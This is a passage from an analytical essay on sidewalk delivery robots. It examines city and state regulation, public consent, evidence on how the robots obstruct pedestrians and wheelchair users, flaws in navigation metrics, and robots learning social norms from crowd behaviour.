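The worst outcome of such an experiment came in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. The state's governor had encouraged these tests by executive order. A delivery robot is far lighter and slower, so the danger is smaller, but pedestrians have just as little choice about taking part.

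Medical researchers normally need the consent of every participant. US rules for federally funded research let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare. These rules don't govern a company testing its own delivery service, but they are a useful comparison. A sidewalk pilot would easily meet the practicability condition. The risk depends on who is passing, and it may not be minimal for a wheelchair user who might get stuck in the road.

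In 2016, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed conditions for introducing technologies whose effects nobody fully knows yet. These conditions include approval by a democratically legitimate body, a gradual increase in scale, a real possibility of stopping, and extra protection for vulnerable people.

San José, California, has done less well on the first of these. In 2026 it let Coco run 20 robots downtown and Serve start a similar service on informal terms, while staff were still writing the rules on permits, insurance and liability, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. A city transport official described this as a learning phase. Los Angeles has had formal rules for longer, but according to a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), the city had not reassessed its pilot's outcomes or fees since adopting the pilot. When nobody evaluates a trial, the city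 learns very little from it, even though the public is exposed to the risks of an experiment.

San Francisco tightened its rules on December 16, 2025, when its supervisors unanimously approved an 18-month pause on new outdoor laboratories. The pause stops DoorDash from testing delivery drones in a parking lot next to an affordable housing complex unless it first gets special authorisation. Jackie Fielder, the supervisor who introduced the measure, said such companies "can no longer do what they want, when they want", according to Davis Vanguard's *San Francisco Halts DoorDash's Drone Delivery Plans with New Legislation* (2025).

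### How cities have decided

Kovacic, Marvin and While's *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (2024) uses policy documents and interviews to study California's cities, which have tried prohibitive, permissive and collaborative regulation. The same three approaches exist elsewhere, and a city can move from one to another within months.

Toronto banned robots from its sidewalks, in a process that disabled people started. In September 2021, Ontario's transport ministry proposed a pilot for robots weighing up to 125 kilograms, in any municipality that opted in. The robots would have to yield to pedestrians, but councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam noted in the City of Toronto's *Automated Micro-Utility Device Oversight and Regulations* (2021) that there were "no details on how". On November 15, the Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee's *Automated Micro-Utility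 Devices* (2021) recommended a ban. Wong-Tam, who chaired the committee, drafted a motion to prohibit operating robots on sidewalks, with a $150 penalty for parking or leaving one there.

Toronto's city council banned sidewalk robots in December 2021, pending consultation and a staff study in the first half of 2022, according to AODA Alliance's *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021). Carey (2021) reported in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* that the ban was to last until a provincial pilot was in place. In 2026, MyJoyOnline still listed Toronto among the cities that prohibit sidewalk robots.

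The ban may cover too much. Wong-Tam's draft defined the devices as anything automated or remotely controlled that runs on more than muscle power and carries no passengers. This exempts a powered wheelchair, which carries a passenger, but includes a robot that clears snow from the sidewalk and, read literally, a robotic suitcase that leads a blind person.

San Francisco's rules nearly prohibit sidewalk delivery robots. Since December 2017, section 794 of the city's Public Works Code has allowed them only for testing, with a limit of three per company and nine citywide. They may go no faster than three miles per hour, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet. The sidewalk must have an effective width of at least six feet or otherwise leave room for disabled people to travel during the test. The widest robot allowed in Pennsylvania would need 68 inches, four inches less than that, to share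 a sidewalk with a wheelchair.

The section also gives the people who will meet the robot more say than most laws do. An applicant must post notices along the proposed route for 20 days, the city must hold a public hearing on every application, and anyone who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Board of Supervisors for $525. The clerk may have a policy of waiving the fee for neighbourhood groups and people who can't afford it. The company can't operate any robots during the appeal, which may take about three months, so a single objector can delay a test but not veto it.

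However, a city running such a small trial, with nine robots, could not have discovered the problem that led a dozen robots to jam a Chicago sidewalk in August 2026. They were leaving their station for the day when a "deployment error" made several reroute at once, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

The record of Chicago City Council's *Ordinance O2022-2365* (2022) shows that the council approved the delivery robot pilot on September 21, 2022, with 48 votes in favour. Coco got a licence two years later, and Serve followed in September 2025 with a territory of 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The city's transport department said it was testing whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". This is a stricter standard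 than most cities set, and residents soon told the city that the robots did not meet it. Robertson's petition to pause the pilot grew from over 800 signatures in late 2025 to about 4,400.

After the survey in La Spata's ward, Coco agreed to stay within its existing territory, and the robots are now banned from two small areas of the city. Serve's head of government affairs protested that the service was an option for the consumer and "not a mandate," as quoted in Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. The person placing the order does have that choice, but whether everyone else must keep sharing the sidewalk with the robots depends on whether the council votes to extend the pilot beyond May 2027.

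Serve began robot deliveries in Glendale in January 2025, before the public had agreed to them, and later acknowledged that it had caught city leaders off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. On March 31, 2026, the council voted 3–2 to bring back a proposal for a moratorium, as Butcher reported in *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*. When the proposal came up again on July 14, Serve could cite 20,000 deliveries for 182 local businesses. The council declined to impose a moratorium and voted 3–2 for a citywide pilot, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*.

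On September 22 it adopted a one-year programme that lets two operators run 30 robots each once they have signed agreements with the city. According to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, the city can cancel the agreements on 30 days' notice even if the operator has done nothing wrong. Kassakhian, by then the mayor, voted no.

The city eventually gave its permission, over the objection of the man who had complained that nobody asked for it. This is how collective consent is supposed to work, but the order of events probably mattered. A council that votes before a launch has only the company's promises to consider. After 20 months, a moratorium would have taken a working service away from restaurants that liked it. The default also differs between cities, since operators in Chicago need a majority to continue, while those in Glendale could continue unless a majority voted to stop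 them.

### Fees and data

Other cities bargain with the operators. West Hollywood began its pilot in 2020 and considered a new ordinance and new agreements in December 2025. It now takes $4 per robot per day from Serve's and Coco's advertising revenue, according to Next City, and puts this, along with their fees and fines, into an accessibility fund. The city expects the programme to raise between $40,000 and $80,000 a year. That could pay for some useful repairs, but the daily charge is the same whether or not a robot blocks ramps. Only the penalties for accessibility violations give an operator a financial reason to behave better, and they depend on somebody noticing the violation.

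Washington, D.C., requires Robot.com to hand over the data it collects on sidewalk defects. If the city used that data to make repairs, it could help wheelchair users more than the robots hinder them. According to Next City, Los Angeles seems to be the only city to have done so thus far, with three new ramps in Venice.

### When the state overrules the city

A city can withhold consent only if its state lets it. An Arizona statute reproduced by FindLaw bars cities from regulating robots inconsistently with state law, but lets them exclude robots from specified zones, either entirely or at certain hours. The Iowa Code's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2024) also prohibits local ordinances that conflict with the state's rules. According to FindLaw, Georgia lets cities keep robots off school and hospital grounds and limit their hours, but the limits on hours cannot apply between sunrise and sunset.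 A Georgia city therefore could not use those limits to ban robots at lunchtime, when they bother more people than at midnight.

By contrast, a 2026 Tennessee law allows the robots but lets local governments ban them. In New Mexico, DoorDash asked legislators in July to stop cities from adding their own taxes, fees or rules, except for public safety. State senator Linda Trujillo called this a "huge red flag", according to KANW's *Delivery company DoorDash wants to roll out robots on New Mexico roads* (2026). The public safety exception might let a city protect its curb ramps, but probably not charge a fee like West Hollywood's.

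A state override moves the decision to a larger electorate, many of whom will never meet a robot, but it doesn't remove the public's consent, because state legislators are elected too. Operators have a fair point that a robot company can't easily follow different rules in every suburb, but sidewalks also differ from place to place. In Route Fifty's *Food Delivery Robots Gaining Popularity* (2021), a representative of the National League of Cities said that a sidewalk robot in Los Angeles is probably different from one in a smaller place.

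Tennessee's law and Ontario's proposed opt-in offer a sensible compromise, in which the state or province standardises things like brakes and insurance while each city decides whether to allow robots. Starship told Route Fifty that it operated only where local governments and community groups had approved. A company that keeps to that policy would lose little if the law required such approval.

### From a permit to a path

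In a navigation system, public agreement would set limits that apply before the cost function compares routes. The city would decide where robots are allowed at a given time and how many can be on the street. The operator could send out another robot only if the number already there was below the limit, and the planner would search only for paths that stay inside the allowed area. If the council withdrew its permission, robots would be allowed nowhere and would stay in their depots.

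Sarathy and colleagues note that people can attach conditions to their consent and revoke it at any time. A permit can work similarly, such as by lapsing if an operator's robots block ramps more than ten times in a month. To enforce this, the city would need to know where the robots stopped. Next City reports that more cities now require operators to share locations in a common format, the Mobility Data Specification. But satellite positions can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, so they may not show whether a robot waited on a ramp or two metres behind it. The city would also need camera footage or inspectors.

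A permit to deploy robots may leave almost everything about how they should behave undecided. NJDOT BPRC, a New Jersey centre for walking and cycling, lists unclear expectations about robots' behaviour in shared spaces as a problem. Even San Francisco's detailed rules require only that robots yield the right of way. Like Pennsylvania's, they leave unclear what a robot already standing on a ramp must do.

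An ordinance proposed in Miami-Dade County, Florida, shows how hard it is to write better rules. It would keep robots out of crosswalks, wheelchair ramps and school zones while school speed limits apply, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026). If the speed-limit condition applies only to school zones, robots could never use a ramp or a crosswalk and could hardly cross a street. If it applies to all three places, a robot could wait on a ramp for most of the day. The ordinance would also limit idling on sidewalks to 30 minutes, but that wouldn't have helped Alisa Grishman, whom a robot held up for three light cycles. Commissioners were due to take a final vote on November 17, 2026.

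Requiring public agreement can't replace the other views of what a robot owes bystanders. A council could approve a speed limit and leave the rest to the company, require robots to give way in staged tests, or put pedestrians first at every ramp. All three policies would have the public's consent, but a wheelchair user would fare very differently under each.

### Majorities and disabled people

A vote also takes no account of how much each voter has to lose. A robot that weighs the burdens it puts on people is at least designed to estimate this. A resident who wants cheaper noodles gets the same single vote as one who might have to climb a curb in traffic. Wheelchair users make up perhaps 1 or 2 percent of Americans, so they can't win such a vote without allies.

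Ara Najarian, who was mayor of Glendale when the council first debated the robots, opposed a moratorium partly because "they're not knocking down disabled people." By that standard, the robot that blocked Ackerman's ramp would be acceptable because it didn't knock anyone down. City staff later met the operators, studied neighbouring cities and surveyed 38 businesses. The 13 businesses that used the robots rated them 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Butcher's report mentions no similar survey of wheelchair users.

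In Toronto, where the minority won, 2,365 people signed a petition called *Stop Toronto City Hall from banning innovation*, complaining that some 50 people who wanted the ban had unfair influence. Most of those who signed stood to lose a convenience, while a blind person or wheelchair user could lose safe passage along a street. The petition's case is stronger if only numbers count, but weaker once these losses are compared.

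Disabled people do not all want the same thing either. Sheri Burns, a disability advocate in San José, worries about people who use wheelchairs and walkers, but told reporters that the robots could also give residents with limited mobility more ways to get groceries. A council that consulted one disabled person and assumed the rest agreed would miss these differences.

Defenders of public agreement can reply that a good permit protects minorities from the majority that grants it. San Francisco's width rule applies no matter how popular the robots become, and a city must comply with the ADA however its council votes. National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!* describes permit rules for robots at businesses that serve the public, which took effect in San Mateo County, California, on October 29, 2026. Businesses must plan for accessible pathways, keep a public log of complaints and immediately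 stop using any robot they have reason to believe has hurt someone. Those rules focus on robots at business premises, but a city could include the same terms in a permit for its sidewalks.

Affected people could also have a formal role. Wong-Tam said that her committee's job was to make sure that disabled people had "a voice to city council", according to Global News. But the committee could only advise, and another council might have ignored it. A stronger arrangement would let a disability committee suspend a permit when robots break its accessibility terms. The full council could overrule the committee only in a public vote. The committee might sometimes be too cautious, but the council would have to explain in public why it was putting the robots back. Under this arrangement, the tests in Pittsburgh could have restarted after Ackerman's complaint only if disabled residents had agreed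 or the council had overruled them in a recorded vote.

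## How large the costs to bystanders are and who bears them

If robots delayed everyone on a street by about one second a day, legal limits and a modest weight on bystanders' time would probably be enough. Giving bystanders strict priority would reduce deliveries to spare people a delay they barely notice. But the delay may instead fall on a few wheelchair users who keep finding a ramp blocked, while most people lose no time. The total delay might be the same, but a robot that considered only the total would treat those few people badly, so the case for a cap or for strict priority would be much stronger.

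Which description is more accurate is a question of fact. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how often robots get in people's way, but much less about which people they obstruct.

### Five days on an Arizona campus

The most detailed counts come from Northern Arizona University, where Starship began running a fleet of 30 robots in March 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed ten busy sites there in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of footage, mostly from mealtimes and breaks between classes. MacGregor and Young reported in Policy Options that this five-day study documented 40 dangerous near-misses and another 60 moderate-risk interactions, and that the robots were mostly to blame. The study's own figures are slightly different, and its evidence about blame is less clear.

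For each encounter, the study measured the "post-encroachment time", the gap between one party leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other arriving there. It classed gaps of up to 1.5 seconds as dangerous and longer gaps of up to 3 seconds as moderate. After excluding cases where people had approached a robot on purpose, 201 interactions remained, 169 of them with pedestrians and 23 with cyclists. Of these 192, 40 were dangerous and 66 were moderate.

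"Dangerous" is a strong word for some of these cases. A pedestrian who reaches a spot 1.5 seconds after a robot has left it was about two metres away when it left, and people on busy paths routinely pass each other that closely. The thresholds come partly from research on cyclists and turning cars, which do far more damage than a robot at four miles per hour. Gehrke and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". They also didn't measure how closely pedestrians passed one another, so the figures can't show that robots were worse than people. The twelve pedestrian cases with a gap of zero are more worrying. Each was either a collision or a moment when someone's body was directly above the robot, and the category doesn't separate the two.

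The claim about blame seems to rest on the finding that the robot reached the crossing point first in 57% of interactions. But whoever is ahead gets there first, whether or not they have behaved badly. Who changed course is more useful evidence. Pedestrians swerved in 105 of their 169 interactions and stopped in only three. The robots did most of the stopping, and the study's totals imply that they stopped completely in roughly a third of all interactions. The robots did respond to people, but people still have to go around a robot that stops in their path.

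How common these interactions were depends on whether they are counted per pedestrian or per robot. The average counts at the ten sites imply that, very roughly, pedestrians passed the cameras 76,000 times and robots passed them 3,000 times during the hours reviewed. A pedestrian passing a site therefore had about a 1 in 450 chance of an interaction and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a dangerous one, while a robot had an interaction about once in every 15 passes. An operator could fairly cite the rate per pedestrian, and a critic the much higher rate per robot.

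The interactions also clustered in particular places. One site, with three intersecting paths, accounted for 55 of the 169 interactions with pedestrians. Another, where the path was less than 10 feet wide, had 29. A third, on a 19-foot-wide path with no intersections, had none even though more than 200 pedestrians passed in a typical 15 minutes, but fewer robots used it. Head-on meetings tended to be milder, probably because people could see the robot coming. Someone whose daily route includes a narrow path or a busy junction will therefore be affected much more than the campus average suggests.

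Gehrke and colleagues sorted people into pedestrians, cyclists and others, so their counts can't show whether wheelchair users fared worse. They measured the time between a robot leaving the spot where paths cross and a person arriving there. This measure would also have missed Ackerman's encounter in Pittsburgh, because a robot parked on a ramp never leaves that spot.

The researchers also surveyed people on campus about how comfortable they would be in filmed encounters where they had to dodge an oncoming robot. People who often ordered from the robots were more comfortable, while those who had changed their path because of a robot were less so. A company that surveyed only its customers would therefore probably underestimate how much people mind its robots.

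### Curiosity in four cities

Tests of Kiwibot's delivery robots in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County went much more calmly. *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose*, by Howell, Steckler and Larco, is the official account. In Streetsblog USA's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians*, Larco said that there were no real problems between pedestrians and robots and that "there was more curiosity than anything". One reason, he suggested, was that each city had fewer than ten robots and some of their usual routes had very few people on them.

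In the second half of 2021, a Carnegie Mellon University team observed the robots in the Pittsburgh test for 25 hours over 16 sessions and interviewed eight passers-by (Weinberg and colleagues, 2023, *Sharing the Sidewalk*). They saw no collisions or near-collisions. This supports Larco's account but isn't independent evidence for it, because Pittsburgh was one of his four cities.

The robots also operated in very favourable conditions. No more than three were active at once, many routes followed wide or quiet sidewalks, and the robots did not run in heavy rain or snow. They also avoided much of one neighbourhood, Garfield, because its sidewalks were cracked, blocked or missing. Residents placed only nine orders in six months, so Kiwibot sent the robots on 1,400 simulated deliveries to create more encounters with pedestrians. Real orders therefore accounted for almost none of any inconvenience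 to pedestrians.

Most of that inconvenience was small, but it sometimes spread to other people. A woman with two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot, and the dogs began to bark. She pulled them close and stepped into the street to give the robot room. A cyclist swerved around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. The robot had done nothing wrong, and a record of its movements would show only that it had passed a woman at a reasonable distance.

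Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw disabled people meet the robots, but they interviewed one woman who had met one on a crosswalk while using her wheelchair. She liked its face and rated its safety five out of five because, she said, the robots "stop if something is in their way". Stopping lets a wheelchair user go past on a crosswalk, but it wouldn't have helped her if the robot had stopped on the ramp.

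The choice of routes may have made such encounters less likely. Broken pavement and missing ramps stop both robots and wheelchairs, and according to Streetsblog USA, the robots in Detroit struggled to cross a wide road with a short walk signal and an inaccessible median. Wheelchair users have the fewest ways around an obstacle in places like these. Operators will presumably send robots to more such places as the robots improve, and a pilot that avoids them can't show what will happen there.

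### Interviews and videos

Interviews can reach people whom a street observer would miss. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 24 people about robots and shared scooters, concentrating on Pittsburgh and Seattle. They spoke to disabled residents, activists, officials and people who worked for the companies, among others. Their main contribution is showing that a blocked sidewalk adds to other obstacles. For example, disabled activists in the San Francisco Bay Area had protested against early designs for new train cars that left less room for wheelchairs than the old ones. A robot on the station ramp gives someone who has already had trouble with the train another reason not to make the trip.

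The study can't show how often any of this happens, because its participants were chosen from people involved in the issue, and Ackerman herself was a co-author. That doesn't make her account less reliable, but the 24 interviews would look much the same whether they included every blocked wheelchair user in both cities or only a tenth of them.

There are many online videos of these robots, but they give little information about the people in them. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments for *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024). They looked for situations where robots needed to communicate better, and found that robots should help several people negotiate a path at once, explain their own unexpected behaviour and ask for help when they reach their limits. Designers could use this list, but it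 doesn't show how often each situation occurs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that creators may stage their videos and that researchers know little about who the creators are.

People also post what is funny or alarming, and hardly anyone uploads a video of a robot passing without incident. The video of Chaney's collision has 26 million views, but that figure doesn't measure how many other scooter riders have had similar collisions. But some serious incidents will never appear online, because a person stuck in the road as the light changes is unlikely to film it.

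### What a collision can do

Collisions may be rare, but they could seriously harm bystanders. According to Policy Options, crash tests have shown that a 60-kilogram robot travelling at 11 kilometres per hour can severely injure the person it hits. Children are at greater risk than adults because the robot is more likely to hit them directly in the head or torso.

Robots like Starship's are less dangerous than the one in the crash tests. They generally weigh no more than 45 kilograms and travel at up to 7 kilometres per hour. At that weight and speed, a robot has about 85 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed), compared with 280 for the one in the tests. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, which also depends on the robot's shape and padding and on whether the person falls. But the law sometimes allows robots with far more energy than the one tested. A robot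 at Pennsylvania's maximum weight and speed for pedestrian areas would have about 3,600 joules, or 13 times as much.

A crash test can't show how likely a crash is, because testers stage the crash. Small robots moving at walking pace probably cause few serious injuries, although the lawsuit over the parking attendant in Arizona shows that somebody may still get badly hurt. A single injury rate would also hide differences in risk between people, because a robot that bruises an adult's shin could hit a toddler in the face.

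### What complaint counts miss

Cities often rely on complaints because they cost almost nothing to collect. Pittsburgh recorded 17 incidents involving third parties during its pilot, though the categories that Weinberg and colleagues list add up to only 15. Residents reported some incidents through 911 and 311, and Kiwibot's staff reported others. People kicked a robot in seven incidents, flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster in three, and committed vandalism, such as graffiti, in three more. The other two were collisions, one with a vehicle and one with a customer sitting at a café. Because 13 of the 15 were things people did to robots, an official who had only this list would learn very little about how robots affect people.

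A person who wants to complain about a robot has to know whom to complain to. The Pittsburgh team overheard three women at a bus stop wondering who owned the robot that had just gone by. They also overheard a painter who had heard that it delivered the mail. Each robot had a code on top that linked to the city's web page about the pilot, but people had to stand over the robot while it kept still to scan the code, and the researchers never saw anyone scan one.

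Even people who know where to complain may not think it worthwhile. A two-minute delay hardly justifies a five-minute phone call, and anyone who saw how strangers treated Ackerman and Chaney might prefer to keep quiet. Ten complaints a year would mean 20 blocked ramps if half of the people who found one blocked reported it, but a thousand if only one in a hundred did. A city can't estimate the number of blocked ramps from complaints without knowing what share of people complain.

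Complaints can also exaggerate a problem, because people who object to the robots on principle may report every minor nuisance. Trends are hard to interpret too, since a fall in complaints might mean that the robots have improved, that people have given up on getting a response, or that those who used to complain now take another street.

Operators could fill many of these gaps, since their robots carry cameras and record where they stop. But a published figure such as Serve's delivery completion rate doesn't help, because a delivery counts as complete even if the robot made someone wait in the road.

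### How navigation metrics score a robot

Engineers usually test whether a robot moves considerately using a set of standard measures. Some describe the robot's own motion, on the assumption that a robot that gets along well with people can move quickly and smoothly. Others measure how close it came to people, or how long it spent inside their personal space. A third group are predictive, such as "time to collision", which is how long two parties would take to collide if both kept the same speed and direction.

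None of these measures records who moved aside. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, showed this with a very simple simulation. They placed a robot and a person 20 metres apart and had each head for the other's starting point. Each either gave way or carried straight on, and they scored the results with ten common measures. The table below shows three of those measures, with a new one of their own in the last column. "Jerk" is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a lower figure means smoother movement.

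| Who gave way | Robot's greatest jerk | Clearing distance | Shortest time to collision | Responsibility (robot, person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 0 | 1.18 | 3.63 | 0, 1 |
| Only the robot | 0.88 | 1.18 | 3.63 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 0.89 | 1.54 | 4.79 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The robots in the first two rows behave in opposite ways, but the distance and the time to collision are the same for both. The only standard measures that differ are those of the robot's own motion, and they favour the robot that barged through, because it never had to turn. An engineer choosing between the two on standard scores would therefore choose the robot that was ruder to the people it passed.

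This matters outside simulations because people are good at getting out of the way. To provoke conflicts, researchers in the Dutch city of Delft steered a robot without regard for pedestrians. Yu and colleagues report that people tended to avoid it or stop to look at it. *Robots Among Us*, which includes an hour's count of how people and delivery robots moved around each other, concludes that people are unsure where a robot will go next because they can't read it through eye contact or body language. Keeping clear is a sensible response, and it makes even a robot that ignores pedestrians look safe.

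Wenzel and Probst's remedy starts by predicting how close the two parties will come if neither changes course. Call that distance d, and let r₁ and r₂ be their radii. The "conflict potential" at that moment is

CP = max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

The potential is 1 if the two parties are heading straight for each other and 0 if they will miss. Its sum over time is the intensity of the conflict, which was 4.91 when one party gave way and 3.89 when both did. To find out who resolved the conflict, Wenzel and Probst compare the potential at each step with what it would have been if one party had kept its previous velocity. Any reduction counts as that party's contribution, and the totals give the responsibility scores in the table.

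The measure would be an improvement for moving robots, though so far its support comes from a handful of simulated meetings between two agents. It works less well for a parked robot. Like Probst and colleagues' later metric, it can't show that the robot caused the conflict. If a wheelchair user stops in front of the robot and waits for it to leave the ramp, the formula gives no answer, because it calculates d by dividing by their relative speed, which is then zero.

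### The view from above and the view up close

Even a measure that records who gave way leaves out how the encounter felt. Researchers often judge a robot's path by showing people a video or diagram of it from above, which is not how anyone on a sidewalk sees it. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, used virtual reality to test whether the viewpoint matters. From overhead and from the positions of the pedestrians nearest to and farthest from the robot, their 24 participants watched it pass between two groups of pedestrians. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 metres from the farthest.

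People found the same paths more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint than from above. The averages were about 2.7 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale that combined ratings such as "scary" and "creepy". The difference was statistically significant but modest, and both scores were at the calm end of the scale. Ratings of how friendly and trustworthy the robot seemed did not differ significantly between the two viewpoints. A designer who works from overhead views may therefore judge a robot's friendliness about right but underestimate how much it disturbs the person beside it.

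Agrawal and colleagues also had the robot nod its head at the participant in some trials. For the nearest pedestrian, the nod raised the friendliness rating from 3.5 to 4.5, but the robot was no less disturbing. The faces and polite phrases that companies give their robots can likewise make people like a robot more without reducing the burden it places on them.

Everyone in the study had normal or corrected vision, and the average age was 27. Jafari and colleagues built their comfort predictor from the ratings of a similar group of 32 people aged 23 to 41, 20 of whom already knew something about mobile robots. They walked toward a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide, and their comfort rose steeply as the closest distance increased towards half a metre, then levelled off. A five-foot sidewalk may not offer that much room, since a person half a metre across would have about 20 centimetres to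 spare beside the widest robot that Pennsylvania allows.

A planner that used this predictor would be estimating the comfort of young adults in a wide corridor. Its estimates might be badly wrong for an 80-year-old with a walker, who can't step aside quickly and for whom a fall is more dangerous. The error would be hard to notice, because the predictor would still produce a confident estimate for everyone the robot passed.

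### A low average and a blocked ramp

The average delay can be short even when some people face a serious problem. Suppose people on a street encounter robots 1,000 times in one week. In 980 of these encounters, a person on foot loses one second. The other 20 involve wheelchair users, who lose one second in 15 of them but in five find a ramp blocked and need four minutes to take another route.

| Group | Encounters | Blocked routes | Average delay |
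|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 980 | 0 | 1 second |
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 5 | 61 seconds |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 seconds |

An operator could truthfully report that its robots delay people by 2.2 seconds on average, and by no more than a second in 99% of encounters, even if wheelchair users can't get through in a quarter of theirs. The 99% figure leaves out these worst cases because blocked routes make up only half of one percent of all encounters.

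A software update might make the robots faster, cutting ordinary delays to half a second, but also cause them to block one more ramp, so that wheelchair users have to go around six times instead of five. The average delay for everyone would still drop from 2.2 seconds to 1.9. An engineer trying to reduce the average would welcome the update, and it would also count as an improvement for a robot designed to give everyone's seconds equal weight.

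The week looks worse if the same people meet robots repeatedly. Suppose the 20 encounters belong to four wheelchair users who live nearby and meet a robot five times each. If each encounter has a one in four chance of blocking their route, each person has about a 76% chance of being blocked at least once that week. They would soon allow extra time for every trip, and a count of encounters would miss the extra time spent on trips when no robot appeared.

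The numbers are invented, and real robots may block ramps far less often, but the published studies couldn't rule out a similar problem. If 1 or 2 percent of the pedestrians at Northern Arizona University used wheelchairs, only two or three of the 169 interactions there would have involved a wheelchair user.

### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful figure would be the number of encounters per kilometre that robots travel, broken down by the mobility aid, if any, that the person was using. Encounters should include those where a stationary robot is in someone's way, as well as those where a robot passes close by. The record of each should show who changed course, how much time the person lost, and whether they had to turn back, ask for help or leave the sidewalk. A city would also need to know how many people in each group use the street, since ten blocked wheelchair users would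 be half of a group of 20 but only 0.5% of a group of 2,000.

Showing that an event is rare takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 in n. To show that robots block wheelchair users in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users and find no blocked routes. If wheelchair users account for 1 or 2 percent of encounters, researchers would have to record between 150,000 and 300,000 encounters in all. A team with a few cameras couldn't manage this, but a fleet of robots that are already filming could do it fairly quickly.

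If the robots did this job, the operator would be assessing its own performance, and it would have to label passers-by as disabled from video they never agreed to appear in. A city could let independent reviewers check a random sample of the footage, publish only the totals and require the company to delete the rest. It could avoid most of the privacy problem by staging tests with paid volunteers, as it could to check how readily a robot gives way. The volunteers could include people who use wheelchairs, walkers and white canes. These tests would show what a robot does when it meets a wheelchair user, but not how often that happens.

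Cameras on robots also can't record people who have stopped coming. If robots drove wheelchair users off a street, the number blocked there would fall to zero, which would look like an improvement unless the city had counted the wheelchair users on the street before the launch and again a year later. The city could also ask a group of disabled residents to keep a diary of their trips for a few months, including the ones they decided not to make.

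## Whether watching crowds can show what bystanders are owed

Two people who meet at a doorway usually settle who goes first in about a second, without speaking. One slows down or turns a shoulder, and the other goes through. Most people would struggle to state the rules they follow. A robot that could infer those rules from how people move would learn norms that no engineer knew how to write down.

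Many researchers want robots to learn by watching crowds because hand-written rules work poorly. Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, complain that handcrafted reward functions "reduce social behavior to static criteria". For example, a robot trained to keep a fixed minimum distance from people may do well on a quiet path but freeze in a crowd, according to Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ACME*. Customs also differ between places. People tend to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. A robot that learned from local pedestrians would choose the correct side without anyone programming it to.

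There is also a political argument for learning the robot's weights from crowds. A custom that thousands of people follow every day has at least some public support, and the company would have less say over weights that came from it.

### From observed paths to a cost function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of how people walked. Engineers describe each path by a few features, such as how long it took, how close it came to other people and how fast the person was going at the time. They then assume that every walker was trying to keep down a cost of this form:

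cost of a path = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are unknown. People don't always choose the best path, so the most common version of the method assumes only that they are more likely to take paths with a lower cost, with a probability proportional to e^(−cost). A computer adjusts the weights until the paths people took become as likely as possible. The robot then uses the same weights to score its own paths.

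An invented example shows what the weights mean. On an empty sidewalk, 88% of people choose a route that is two seconds quicker than the other. The ratio of 88 to 12 is about e², so the slower route's penalty must be 2 units larger, or 1 unit per second. When someone is coming the other way, a walker can pass close by or take one extra second to leave more room. If 80% leave more room, the ratio is 4, or about e^1.4. The wider path's total penalty must therefore be 1.4 units smaller, even though it includes 1 unit for the extra second, so the penalty for passing closely is about 2.4 units. A robot with these weights would accept a two-second delay to avoid passing someone closely, but not a three-second delay.

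One of the best-known studies of this kind is *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning*, which Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues at the University of Freiburg published in 2016. They modelled both the choice to pass on the left or the right and the natural variation in people's paths, and fitted the model so that its features matched, on average, those of the observed behaviour. Using this model, a robot could imitate pedestrians or copy a style taught by remote control, and it navigated among people in an office.

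Newer systems often replace the weighted sum with a neural network. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot and a person approaching a narrow crossing from opposite sides. The network receives an overhead image of the scene, both parties' recent paths, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. For each cell of a grid six metres square, it predicts how desirable it would be for the robot to be there. The robot plans a path through the best cells and revises it every 0.2 seconds. The robot learned to yield to the oncoming person and avoid deadlocks.

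This robot learned from 15 demonstrations by people whom Kathuria and colleagues call experts, so it picked up those people's idea of how a robot should behave, whereas watching a crowd shows only how the people in it behave.

Whichever source engineers use, they still decide whom to record and what information the model receives. If the input doesn't show where curb ramps are, fitting the model can't teach the robot to stay off them.

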